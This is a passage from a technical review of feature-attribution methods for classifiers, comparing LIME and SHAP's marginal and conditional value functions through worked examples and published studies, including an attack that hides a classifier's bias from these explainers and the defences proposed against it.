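A plain linear function of x₁ and x₂ fitted to the log-odds of the two-feature example has slopes (2.5, −1.5), whatever samples one uses. With a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions at (1, 1) are also 2.5 and −1.5, but only because both features are one unit from the baseline. At (3, 1), the slopes are the same, but the contributions are 7.5 and −1.5. At (0, 1), x₁ contributes nothing, although its slope is still 2.5.

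LIME's interpretable features turn slopes into contributions. For an image classifier whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that the coefficient of a patch is

βⱼ = Σ (weight of pixel) · (pixel value − replacement value)

summed over the pixels in the patch. A patch of uniform colour therefore gets a coefficient of zero if LIME replaces it with its own average, however large its weights are. This is the right answer to how much the output changes when the average colour replaces the patch, and the wrong one to where the classifier is sensitive. The tabular version gives contributions too, but it compares the average of the original bin with the other bins, which is why it cannot tell (1, 1) from (3, 1).

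Real image classifiers are not linear, so their gradients change along the path from the replacement image to the original. Garreau and Mardaoui used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along this path and multiplies it by the difference in pixel values. They summed the results within each patch and compared the five highest-scoring patches with LIME's on 1,000 images per model. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. For networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, the overlap fell from 0.99 with one layer to 0.71 with twelve. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 for patches chosen at random.

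The two methods thus have related targets, and they highlight many of the same patches even on large networks. A ratio of 0.43 corresponds to three shared patches out of five. This relationship does not hold for classifiers that are not smooth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients returns zeros, while LIME still detects changes in output.

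### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this kind of comparison to eight methods. It defines *local function approximation* as choosing a simple function g to minimise the average loss between f and g over random cases near the input. All eight methods fit this definition with a linear g, but they differ in which cases and which loss they use.

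| Method | Random cases near the input x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | x plus vanishingly small normal noise | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | x times a random number close to 1 | Gradient matching |
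| LIME | x with random features set to zero, exponential weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x with a mask that singles out one random feature | Squared error |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features that does not bin them. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient matching penalises the squared difference between the gradients of f and g instead of the difference between their values. KernelSHAP uses weights that make the fitted coefficients Shapley values.

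Methods that add noise to the input return slopes, and methods that multiply the input by noise return contributions against a baseline of zero. At (1, 1), all eight methods would give (2.5, −1.5) for the log-odds of the two-feature example. At (3, 1), the three that add noise would still give (2.5, −1.5), but the five that multiply by it would give (7.5, −1.5). Two methods can therefore give different results for the same linear function even when both describe it perfectly.

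The probability is not linear, so its estimated slopes also depend on the neighbourhood. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 on each feature around (1, 1), C-LIME and SmoothGrad both give about (0.28, −0.17). With very narrow noise, they give the plain gradient, (0.49, −0.29). The log-odds slopes are multiplied by p(1 − p) to give the probability slopes, and this factor is 0.20 at (1, 1) but averages 0.11 over the wider neighbourhood.

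Neither pair of coefficients is better everywhere. At (1, 1), the narrow fit matches the classifier's output of 0.73, while the wide fit returns 0.62. At (2, 1), where the output is 0.97, the wide fit returns 0.90 and the narrow fit returns 1.22, which can't be a probability. Han and colleagues prove a more general "no free lunch" theorem. Let δ be the worst-case loss of the best simple function over all inputs. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst-case loss is at least δ. The proof finds an input where the explanation's loss is at least δ and builds a neighbourhood that contains it.

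The theorem rules out a single explanation that is best for every neighbourhood, but once the neighbourhood and the loss are fixed, the best explanation is the solution to that fitting problem. The theorem rules nothing out if f is linear, because δ is then zero. Han and colleagues use this case to set a minimum requirement, *model recovery*, under which a method should be able to return f exactly if f belongs to the class of simple functions.

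Their framework fixes one problem with LIME by requiring f and g to take the same inputs. LIME fits a function of zeros and ones to a classifier with continuous inputs, which they note is not true function approximation. For example, the coefficients of 5.8 and −2.8 above are correct for LIME's bins, but putting them into a linear function of x₁ and x₂ does not recover the log-odds.

A good local fit may also reveal little about nearby inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines whether an explanation at one input narrows down how the classifier can behave at others. If f is known only to be a polynomial of some degree, its gradient at one input does not narrow this down, because for any labels at any finite number of other inputs, some polynomial fits them and still has the same value and gradient at the first input. If the gradients are bounded and change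 smoothly, the explanation is informative. Better sampling cannot remove this limitation of the plain gradient, because it remains even when the gradient is calculated exactly. Fitting over a wider neighbourhood helps, since the samples then test the classifier at other inputs, but its behaviour between and beyond those inputs remains undetermined.

### Instability and its repairs

*Which LIME should I trust?* 

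Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey LIME and its many variants, and sort the method's known problems into five classes: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. An explanation is unstable if it changes a lot after a minor change in the input, the sampling or the model, or after a second run with nothing changed. They point out that a user who sees this cannot tell whether the classifier or LIME is responsible.

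LIME's coefficients vary between runs because the samples are random, and using more samples reduces this variation. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weights, but the weights don't remove the noise. For the wide fit to the probability in the two-feature example, the coefficient of x₁ has a standard deviation between runs of about 0.02 with 100 samples and 0.003 with 5,000. Convergence is much slower with many features or a narrow kernel. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem gives a sufficient number of samples that contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. The theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary, and their experiments with 5,000 samples agreed well with the theory. Using more samples also takes longer. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the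 Inception image network.

More samples will not remove the jump from 5.8 to 1.5 at the edge of a bin, because the two inputs have different targets. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using thinner bins or none at all. Thinner bins make each jump smaller, and removing the bins turns the coefficients into slopes, so this repair changes what LIME estimates. The R package localModel chooses bins separately for each case, and iml, another R package, uses none, so their coefficients can differ from those of the standard software even with unlimited samples.

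The kernel width is harder to fix. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large value, which avoids the range where coefficients vanish or change sign, but with a wide kernel the coefficients describe the classifier's average behaviour over most of its inputs. Knab and colleagues note that such trade-offs are common among the fixes, since making LIME more local or more stable can also make it slower.

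Checking the fit is a more modest remedy. Ribeiro and colleagues propose measuring how well the linear model matches the classifier on the artificial cases and showing the result to the user. Han and colleagues would measure it on cases held back from the fit, since a linear model can overfit a small sample. They know of no LIME software that does this. In the two-feature example, the wide fit accounts for about 86% of the variance of the probability in its neighbourhood. A much lower figure would suggest that no linear function describes the classifier there. But a high figure doesn't show that the neighbourhood is the right one, since the narrow fit would account for almost 100% of the variance with coefficients nearly twice as large.

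## SHAP with marginal removal: attributing the model's function

Unlike LIME's coefficients, SHAP values always add up to the difference between the prediction and v(∅), the value function's output when no feature is known. What they describe depends on the value function v. *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) says that, except for tree-based models, most users compute the marginal-removal version because it takes less computation.

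### The marginal value function and its variants

Marginal removal replaces the missing features without regard to the known ones, which leaves open where the replacements come from. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several sources of replacement values:

- **A single reference input r**, such as a blank image. Then v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest), and there is nothing to average.
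- **The joint distribution of the missing features.** One picks a real case at random and copies all the missing values from it, which preserves the correlations among them.
- **The product of their separate distributions.** One picks a different case for each missing feature, which destroys those correlations.

The joint distribution and the product of the marginals can give different results. For example, they differ when two binary features are always equal, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability ½, the model outputs x₁·x₂, and the input is (1, 1).

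| Replacement values | v(∅) | v({1}) and v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Joint distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Product of distributions | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |

The joint distribution and the product differ only in v(∅), because correlations among missing features matter only when at least two are missing. The joint version's attributions are the average of the single-reference attributions over all cases in the data. Here the reference (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5 and the reference (1, 1) gives each feature 0, so the average is 0.25.

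A single reference is useful when there is a natural comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a rejected loan application with a reference of the same age as the applicant, so that the whole attribution goes to things the applicant can change. When there is no natural reference, they recommend averaging over many. KernelSHAP does this with a set of background cases. The background cases are part of the target because a different set can give different attributions.

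### SHAP's definition and its software

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP by conditional removal. They note that this is hard to compute and offer two optional simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, marginal removal gives the same values. If the model is also linear, its average output equals its output at the average of the missing features, so one evaluation can replace the average. KernelSHAP assumes independence, so in practice it computes marginal values even when the features are dependent.

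Whether the values from marginal removal are flawed depends on which target one wants. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) treats these values, obtained by assuming independent features, as biased estimates of the conditional values when features are dependent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal was right from the start and that estimating the conditional distributions more accurately makes SHAP worse.

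The history is more confusing for models built from decision trees, which have their own fast algorithm, TreeSHAP. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) still defined the values by conditional expectations. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the algorithm implicitly assumed "the distribution generated by the tree", which is neither the marginal nor the true conditional distribution. By November 2019, Janzing and colleagues had reported that the software's TreeExplainer had changed in line with their argument. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as marginal, but a year later Richman and Wüthrich still listed tree-based methods as the exception to marginal removal. Readers of a published TreeSHAP explanation therefore need to know which version and settings produced it.

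Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, calculates attributions layer by layer, so its results can differ between networks that compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zeros. The Shapley formula gives each feature ⅓. Deep SHAP gives (¼, ¼, ½) if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, and (½, ¼, ¼) if it starts with x₂ and x₃.

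### The linear formula

For a linear model, marginal removal has a simple solution. Let f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and let μⱼ be the mean of feature j. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

v(S) = b + Σ βⱼxⱼ (over known features) + Σ βⱼμⱼ (over missing features)

When feature i joins the known features, its term changes from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The difference is the same for every S, so averaging over sets has no effect, and

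φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The attribution is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. Lundberg and Lee state this formula for independent features, but the derivation uses only the means, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) confirm in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that it also holds for correlated features. Drawing the removed features from their joint distribution, drawing them from the product of their marginal distributions, and setting them to their means therefore all give the same attributions. Lundberg and Lee also give b as the starting value to which the attributions are added, but the starting value is the model's average output, which equals b only if the terms βⱼμⱼ sum to zero.

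In the two-feature example, f(x) = 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ and both means are 0. At (1, 1) the marginal values are v({1}) = 2.5 and v({2}) = −1.5, a gap of 4, and the attributions are

φ₁ = 2.5·(1 − 0) = 2.5 and φ₂ = −1.5·(1 − 0) = −1.5

Setting the classifier's first input to 1, instead of leaving it at a random value, raises the log-odds by 2.5 on average, and setting the second input to 1 lowers them by 1.5. These numbers describe how the model's output changes when someone sets an input by hand.

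The variants disagree again when the output is not linear. If we explain the probability, 0.73, instead of the log-odds, random replacements give attributions of 0.37 for x₁ and −0.14 for x₂, while the reference (0, 0) gives 0.49 and −0.26. Both pairs add up to 0.23.

Two features that play the same role in a function can get different attributions. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ in 50%, their means are 1.9 and 1.5, so at (2, 2) their attributions are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that attributions should explain the output's deviation from its own mean, and the value further from its mean contributes more to that deviation. This seems right, but it means that the attributions depend on the background data as well as the function.

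### Setting an input as an intervention

The main argument for marginal removal comes from the theory of causation. Judea Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable X has the value x from setting it to x, which he writes as do(X = x). Suppose a hidden cause raises three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃. If we observe a high x₁, the hidden cause is probably present, so we should expect x₂ and x₃ to be higher than usual too. If we set x₁ ourselves, we learn nothing about the hidden cause, and x₂ and x₃ keep their usual joint distribution.

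Janzing and colleagues apply this distinction to the model as a piece of machinery. They separate the true features of an object, such as a patient's actual age, from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. Normally the two are equal, but an experimenter can overwrite the inputs. The inputs alone determine the output, so one doesn't have to know how the true features influence each other. It follows that

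E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and the right side is the marginal value function. Overwriting some inputs does not disturb the dependence among the others, so the argument supports the joint distribution of the missing features over the product.

They also tested both removal rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They defined the correct answer as βⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ), which is what marginal removal computes for a linear model. Marginal removal came much closer to this answer, but the experiments couldn't have favoured conditional removal.

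Rozenfeld (2024) shows in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that, with two features, the conditional values are the average of the causal attributions from two worlds, one where x₁ influences x₂ and one where x₂ influences x₁. He concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation and is unsound. This is a good reason not to read conditional values as causal effects. It is a weaker objection to using them only to measure what a feature reveals about the prediction, since that is not a causal claim.

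### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi support marginal removal with an axiom that a *dummy* feature must get zero attribution. A feature is a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Shapley's similar rule applies to v rather than f, and under conditional removal a feature can change v even if f ignores it.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features that are always equal and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Knowing x₂ is enough to work out x₁ and hence the output, so at (1, 1) conditional removal gives each feature 0.25. Marginal removal gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

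This could matter in an audit. If a regulator forbids a lender to use a feature and the lender complies, a non-zero attribution might still lead the regulator to believe that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model did not use seven of its ten features, but conditional removal gave all seven non-zero attributions, while removal using a single reference gave them zero.

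In the two-feature example, x₂ is not a dummy of f, so the dummy axiom permits its attribution of −1.5. The naive Bayes classifier's log-odds are 1.6·x₁, so x₂ is a dummy of that classifier, and marginal removal gives attributions of (1.6, 0). Marginal removal therefore distinguishes f, which corrects for noise, from the naive Bayes classifier, which doesn't, although both were trained on the same data.

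The converse of the axiom is false, because a feature the classifier uses can have zero attribution. At (1, 0), the attribution of x₂ under f is also zero because x₂ is at its mean. A model's output can also depend statistically on a feature the model ignores. If a lender's model never receives an applicant's race, its output may still be correlated with race through a feature such as the postcode.

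### From the model's input to the world

Janzing and colleagues state that their argument concerns only the program's inputs and output, not causal relations outside the computer. This is easy to forget because the word "interventional" suggests advice about what to change. Sarpong and Commey write that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

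Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, show the difference with one function in two settings. The function returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are correlated. In a court, x₁ is a previous offence, x₂ is race and the output is the risk of reoffending. A convict who asks whether the model uses race should be told that it does not, and marginal removal gives this answer by attributing zero to race. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity and the output is the risk of a heart attack. Marginal removal also attributes zero to obesity, but a patient who loses weight may lower their heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

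In the two-feature example, the two kinds of intervention can have opposite effects. Suppose the background noise enters both sensors with equal strength. Making the room quieter by one unit of noise lowers both readings by 1 and the log-odds by 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. Lowering only the classifier's second input by 1 raises the log-odds by 1.5. Marginal removal describes only the second change.

Neither change affects the true class. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant if setting it changes the distribution of the outcome itself. Both sensor readings are causally irrelevant by that definition, because the class influences the readings and not the other way round. A feature can therefore have a large attribution without having any causal effect on the outcome.

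We can safely infer the effect of a real change from the model's function if a person can change one feature without affecting the others. Chen and colleagues, who include real loan data in their comparison, recommend marginal removal for applicants who want to know how to get a loan. This works for an applicant who can correct a single wrong entry, but closing a bank account may change several features at once, and the applicant would then have to add up all the effects.

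### Impossible inputs

The usual objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on cases that cannot exist, such as the children with driving licences in an example from Rozenfeld. Inputs that are possible but very unlikely also matter. In the two-feature example, real cases with x₁ = 3 have an average x₂ of about 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Marginal removal of x₂ draws replacements around 0, and about one in six is below −1, which is nearly three standard deviations below the average for those real cases.

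This does no harm if the classifier is linear, because the same formula applies everywhere. A flexible classifier may do almost anything where it had no training data, and its accuracy on real cases won't show it. The two binary features that are always equal make the problem clear. The functions x₁, x₂ and x₁·x₂ give the same output on every real case, namely 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). With replacements from the joint distribution, their attributions at (1, 1) are nevertheless different:

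| Function | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁·x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All the differences come from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

### Hiding a classifier's bias

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this weakness into an attack. They took classifiers that decided purely by race or gender and built versions that tried to recognise the artificial inputs of LIME or SHAP. These versions used a harmless feature to answer the inputs they flagged as artificial, but still discriminated on real cases. The data covered 6,172 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

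| Result with one harmless feature | Defendants | Communities | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranks the harmless feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranks race or gender first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Altered classifier agrees with the original, LIME attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered classifier agrees with the original, SHAP attack | 91% | 75% | 80% |

Despite the 100% result, the attack on SHAP was incomplete, because the altered classifier for communities changed a quarter of the original decisions. When the attack used two harmless features, it displaced race in only 67% of explanations for defendants and 71% for communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction, which tends to spread them over several features.

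The altered classifier does respond mainly to the harmless feature when averaged over artificial inputs, so the marginal attributions are largely correct for the function as a whole, and the attack did not depend on estimation errors. But the attributions are misleading about how the classifier treats real people. An auditor who uses marginal removal therefore has to assume that the classifier behaves similarly on artificial and real inputs, and a dishonest developer can make that assumption false.

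### Defences

Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of which make the artificial inputs more realistic. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) draws replacement values from generators fitted to the training data. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists others, including one that samples only from the neighbourhood of the case and one that uses *knockoffs*, synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations.

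*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead tries to detect the deception by checking whether a classifier behaves abnormally on the explainer's inputs. If it does, the method tries to repair the explanation. Defending SHAP proved easier than defending LIME, whose inputs are less realistic. The method needs a supply of realistic cases, which can be expensive to collect, and a developer who manipulates only a few explanations may escape detection.

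Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on defendants and got nearly identical results. They also multiplied each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value, and found that the product resisted the existing attacks better than either method alone. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because nobody had designed an attack against the product. It is also unclear what the product measures.

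*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) uses a value function that weights the model's output by the probability density p of the input, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. But the attributions then add up to f(x)p(x) − f(r)p(r), where r is the reference, instead of f(x) − f(r). In the two-feature example, with a reference of (0, 0), the total at (1, 1) would be 0.07 instead of 1.0. The dummy axiom is also weaker, because it guarantees zero attribution only to a feature that affects neither the output nor the density.

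### Whether unrealistic inputs are legitimate

Supporters of marginal removal accept that it uses unrealistic inputs but don't think this makes the target wrong. Rozenfeld attributes the trouble to sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, which are practical problems that can often be reduced. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge the attack by Slack and colleagues but argue that interventions are still valuable for purposes such as detecting bias.

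The three functions of two equal features support this reply. If x₁ is a previous offence and x₂ is race, a court has good reason to care whether a program computes x₁ or x₂, even if the two have coincided in every case so far. The functions differ only on inputs such as (1, 0), where the features differ. An explanation restricted to real cases therefore cannot distinguish them, and conditional removal gives both features 0.25 for all three functions.

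The reply is weaker if the reader wants to know what drives the model's actual decisions. A trained network's response to a child with a driving licence may be an accident of its training, and an average that includes many such responses can hide how the network ordinarily behaves. It would help to report how many of the artificial inputs lie far from the data, and whether leaving those inputs out changes the attributions.

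## SHAP with conditional removal: attributing what features reveal

Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs by drawing the missing features from cases that match the known ones. The value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Each attribution therefore describes how the expected output changes as someone learns more about the case.

### From expected outputs to posteriors

Suppose the classifier is ideal and returns the true posterior, f(x) = P(y | x). Averaging it over the missing features gives

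v(S) = ∫ P(y | x_S, x_rest) · p(x_rest | x_S) dx_rest

The product inside the integral is the joint density of y and the missing features, given the known ones. Integrating over the missing features leaves

v(S) = ∫ p(y, x_rest | x_S) dx_rest = P(y | x_S)

So v(S) is the posterior for someone who has seen only the features in S. It is also what an ideal classifier would return if we trained it on those features alone. With two features, the share of x₂ becomes

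φ₂ = ½[P(y | x₂) − P(y)] + ½[P(y | x₁, x₂) − P(y | x₁)]

The function f no longer appears. For an ideal classifier, the target is therefore what partial knowledge of the case says about the class.

Covert and colleagues treat v(S) as the probability of a class given the features in S. They prove that only conditional removal keeps these probabilities consistent with the laws of probability and with any given distribution of the data. Marginal removal also does this when the features are independent, and a fixed default value does when every case in the distribution has that value. The tree distribution of the older TreeSHAP is not consistent with any distribution. This is a strong argument for conditional removal if v(S) is meant to be a probability of the class, but someone who wants to know how the function responds to its inputs doesn't need v(S) to be one.

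### The two-feature example

Among cases with x₁ = 1, x₂ averages 0.28, so the expected log-odds are 2.5 − 1.5 · 0.28 = 2.08. Among cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ averages 0.6, so the expected log-odds are 2.5 · 0.6 − 1.5 = 0. The gap between v({1}) and v({2}) is 2.08, compared with 4 under marginal removal.

| Input (1, 1) | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, only x₁ known | 2.5 | 2.08 |
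| Log-odds, only x₂ known | −1.5 | 0 |
| Log-odds, both known | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attributions of the log-odds | (2.5, −1.5) | (1.54, −0.54) |
| Probability, only x₁ known | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Probability, only x₂ known | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Probability, both known | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Attributions of the probability | (0.37, −0.14) | (0.28, −0.05) |

Conditional removal gives 0.5, the share of cases with x₂ = 1 that belong to class 1, while marginal removal gives 0.35. Under conditional removal, x₂ still gets a negative share because it lowers the expected output once x₁ is known. The results equal the posterior only in the probability rows, because averaging log-odds is not the same as averaging probabilities. For example, the log-odds of 0.83 are 1.6, not 2.08.

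The identity also fails if the classifier is not ideal. The naive Bayes classifier has log-odds of 1.6·x₁ and ignores x₂. Among cases with x₂ = 1, its average probability for class 1 is about 0.65, although only half of them belong to class 1. This happens because a high x₂ tends to come with a high x₁, which raises the classifier's probability without any adjustment for x₂. For its log-odds at (1, 1), conditional removal gives 1.12 to x₁ and 0.48 to x₂. The share for x₂ is therefore positive even though this classifier ignores x₂, whereas it is negative for the ideal classifier, which uses x₂. Both shares are correct because the target is what a feature reveals about the prediction, which for an imperfect classifier differs from what it reveals about the class.

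### Information about the class

Covert and colleagues also connect conditional removal with information theory. If the classifier is ideal, v(S) measures a standard quantity for each output that one might explain:

| Output explained | What v(S) measures |
|---|---|
| Probability of class y | P(y \| x_S) |
| Log-probability of the true class | How much information the known features give about this case's class |
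| Expected log-probability, given the whole input | How close the posterior from the known features is to the full posterior |
| Log-probability averaged over a dataset | How much information the features in S give about the class on average |

All but the probability include a constant that does not depend on S and so does not affect the attributions. The last three quantities are called pointwise mutual information, negative Kullback–Leibler divergence and mutual information.

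Pointwise mutual information is log [P(y | x_S) / P(y)]. If the case at (1, 1) belongs to class 1, knowing x₁ provides log(0.83/0.50) = 0.51 units of information about its class, knowing x₂ provides none, and knowing both provides 0.38. The attributions are 0.44 for x₁ and −0.06 for x₂, which is negative because learning x₂ after x₁ makes the true class look less likely in this case. Over the whole dataset, the share of x₂ measures its general usefulness and is positive, because an additional feature can never reduce mutual information and x₂ helps to correct for noise.

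No trained classifier is exactly ideal, so these readings are approximations. Replacing the true class with a label drawn from the classifier's own probabilities removes the need to assume an ideal classifier. Conditional removal then measures what the features reveal about that label.

### Three comparisons with marginal removal

Chen and colleagues compared the two removal rules in three studies. One used health survey data from 25,535 people in the United States to predict death within five years. The linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal removal gave BMI an attribution of zero. Because BMI is correlated with features the model uses, conditional removal gave it a substantial share, and the shares of the other features fell.

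Conditional attributions therefore depend on the list of features to be explained. With four features on the list, they were similar to the marginal attributions. Adding BMI changed them, although the model stayed the same. A developer could make an embarrassing feature look less important by adding correlated features to the list. But a non-zero attribution for a feature that is not a model input can be useful to an auditor who suspects that a lender's model has reconstructed applicants' race from other data. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple correlation analysis could also find substitutes for race.

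The second study used loans from the lending site LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by their Shapley values, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. No ranking could have done better than the marginal one, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the log-odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's marginal attribution. The study still shows that the difference is large on real data, and that an applicant who followed the conditional ranking would waste effort on features the model barely uses.

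For the remaining study, they used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so the correct answer was known. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. Both rankings did better than chance, but the conditional one recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list. If the lasso has picked the wrong gene from a correlated group, conditional removal gives some credit to the right one. It also gives credit to genes that have no effect but are correlated with one that does, so the advantage may not carry over to data with a different pattern of correlations.

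The researchers then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Marginal attributions of the elastic net worked about as well as conditional attributions of the lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took 6 hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. For scientific discovery with linear models, changing the model may therefore be better than changing the value function.

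### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a loan applicant, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit a biologist. They consider the model the object of interest in most applications. Their conclusion is sensible, but the label "true to the data" is too strong. Michiels and colleagues object that conditional values are true to both the data and the model, because they describe how the features relate to the output of a particular model, which may have missed the real relationships in the data.

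The naive Bayes classifier supports this objection. With the same data, x₂ gets 0.48 from one classifier and −0.54 from the other, so the data alone cannot determine the attribution. A biologist who wants to learn about genes has to assume that the model is close to the true posterior (or, for a continuous response, to the true average), and conditional removal does not check this. More accurately, marginal values describe the function, and conditional values describe its output as seen by someone who knows the data well but has only some of the features.

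### Estimating the conditional expectation

Conditional values are hard to compute because d features give 2^d sets S, as with marginal values, and each set also needs its own conditional distribution. With continuous features, there are usually no training cases that match the known features exactly, so the obvious approach of averaging over such cases usually fails.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, adapted KernelSHAP for correlated features. They kept its sampling of feature sets but replaced its assumption of independence with an estimate of the conditional distribution. One version assumes that the features are jointly normal. Another uses a Gaussian copula, which allows each feature to have any distribution and assumes that only the dependence between features is Gaussian. A third uses training cases that are similar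 to the input in the known features. Their R package, shapr, is still the usual software for conditional values, whereas the shap package mainly estimates marginal ones, according to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026).

A wrong assumption about the distribution causes an error that more data will not remove. In the two-feature example, the features are normal within each class but not overall, since x₁ has two overlapping peaks. A joint normal distribution fitted to unlimited data would put the average of x₂ among cases with x₁ = 1 at 0.37 instead of 0.28. The attributions would then be (1.48, −0.48) instead of (1.54, −0.54). This error is small, but it may be larger in other cases.

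Regression avoids modeling the distribution. The conditional expectation is the prediction of f(X) from the known features that has the smallest average squared error, so any good regression of the classifier's outputs on the features in S estimates v(S). One can fit a separate regression for each set, or a single *surrogate* that takes the known features and a record of which are missing. Covert and colleagues prove that an optimal surrogate gives exactly the conditional values. Separate regressions are generally more accurate, but 14 features require 16,384 of them.

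Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduce the work by using TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a training set and some new cases and predicts the new cases without further training, so the same network can do the regression for every feature set. The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so the study measured the average squared difference between the prediction of the model being explained and the estimate of v(S). Lower is better, but even perfect estimates would not bring the difference to zero, because the missing features still affect the prediction.

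| Data | Model explained | Assuming independence | Best other estimator | TabPFN, separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 features | Smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | Linear | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

Assuming independence works very badly for the abalone data, where the continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89. Olsen and Christensen emphasise that TabPFN cut the running time for these data to 4 minutes, from about 12 hours with a neural network that generates the missing features, though on different hardware. In their tests, a conventional regression of the same type as the model being explained took less than 4 minutes and had an error of 1.185, so much of the speed-up was already available without TabPFN.

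TabPFN also did poorly on the wine data. Olsen and Christensen call it slightly worse than tree-based regressions for models that are not smooth, but its error on this data was closer to the error from assuming independence than to the best result. Their advice to choose a regression that resembles the model being explained seems more useful than any overall ranking. For census data with 14 features, they report a running time of three days instead of 35, again with a somewhat larger error than the tree-based methods.

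### Confidence intervals

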